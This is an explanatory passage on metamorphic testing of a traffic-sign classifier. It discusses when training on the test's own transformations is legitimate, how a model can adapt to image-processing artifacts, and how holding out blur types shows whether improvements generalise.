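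Training a classifier on the changes used in a metamorphic test can be legitimate when the test's range was chosen for one use. If the car will encounter signs tilted by up to 8 degrees, the classifier should learn to read them at those tilts, and the test measures whether it has. The result becomes misleading when someone treats it as evidence about glare or snow, or uses it to rank the classifier against one that had no such training.

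The classifier may also have adapted to the image processing instead of the tilt. If all the rotated training images had black corners, it may have learned to handle black corners, which never occur on the road. Testing it on photographs from a physically tilted camera would reveal this.

A tester can leave some image changes out of training to check whether an improvement carries over to them. Suppose developers train the sign classifier on Gaussian blur, and its violation rate falls from 8% to 2% for Gaussian blur but only from 8% to 7% for motion blur. The training has then done little for signs blurred by the car's motion. This check is harder for large vision-language models, because outsiders usually can't find out which changes, or even which test pictures, were in the training data.
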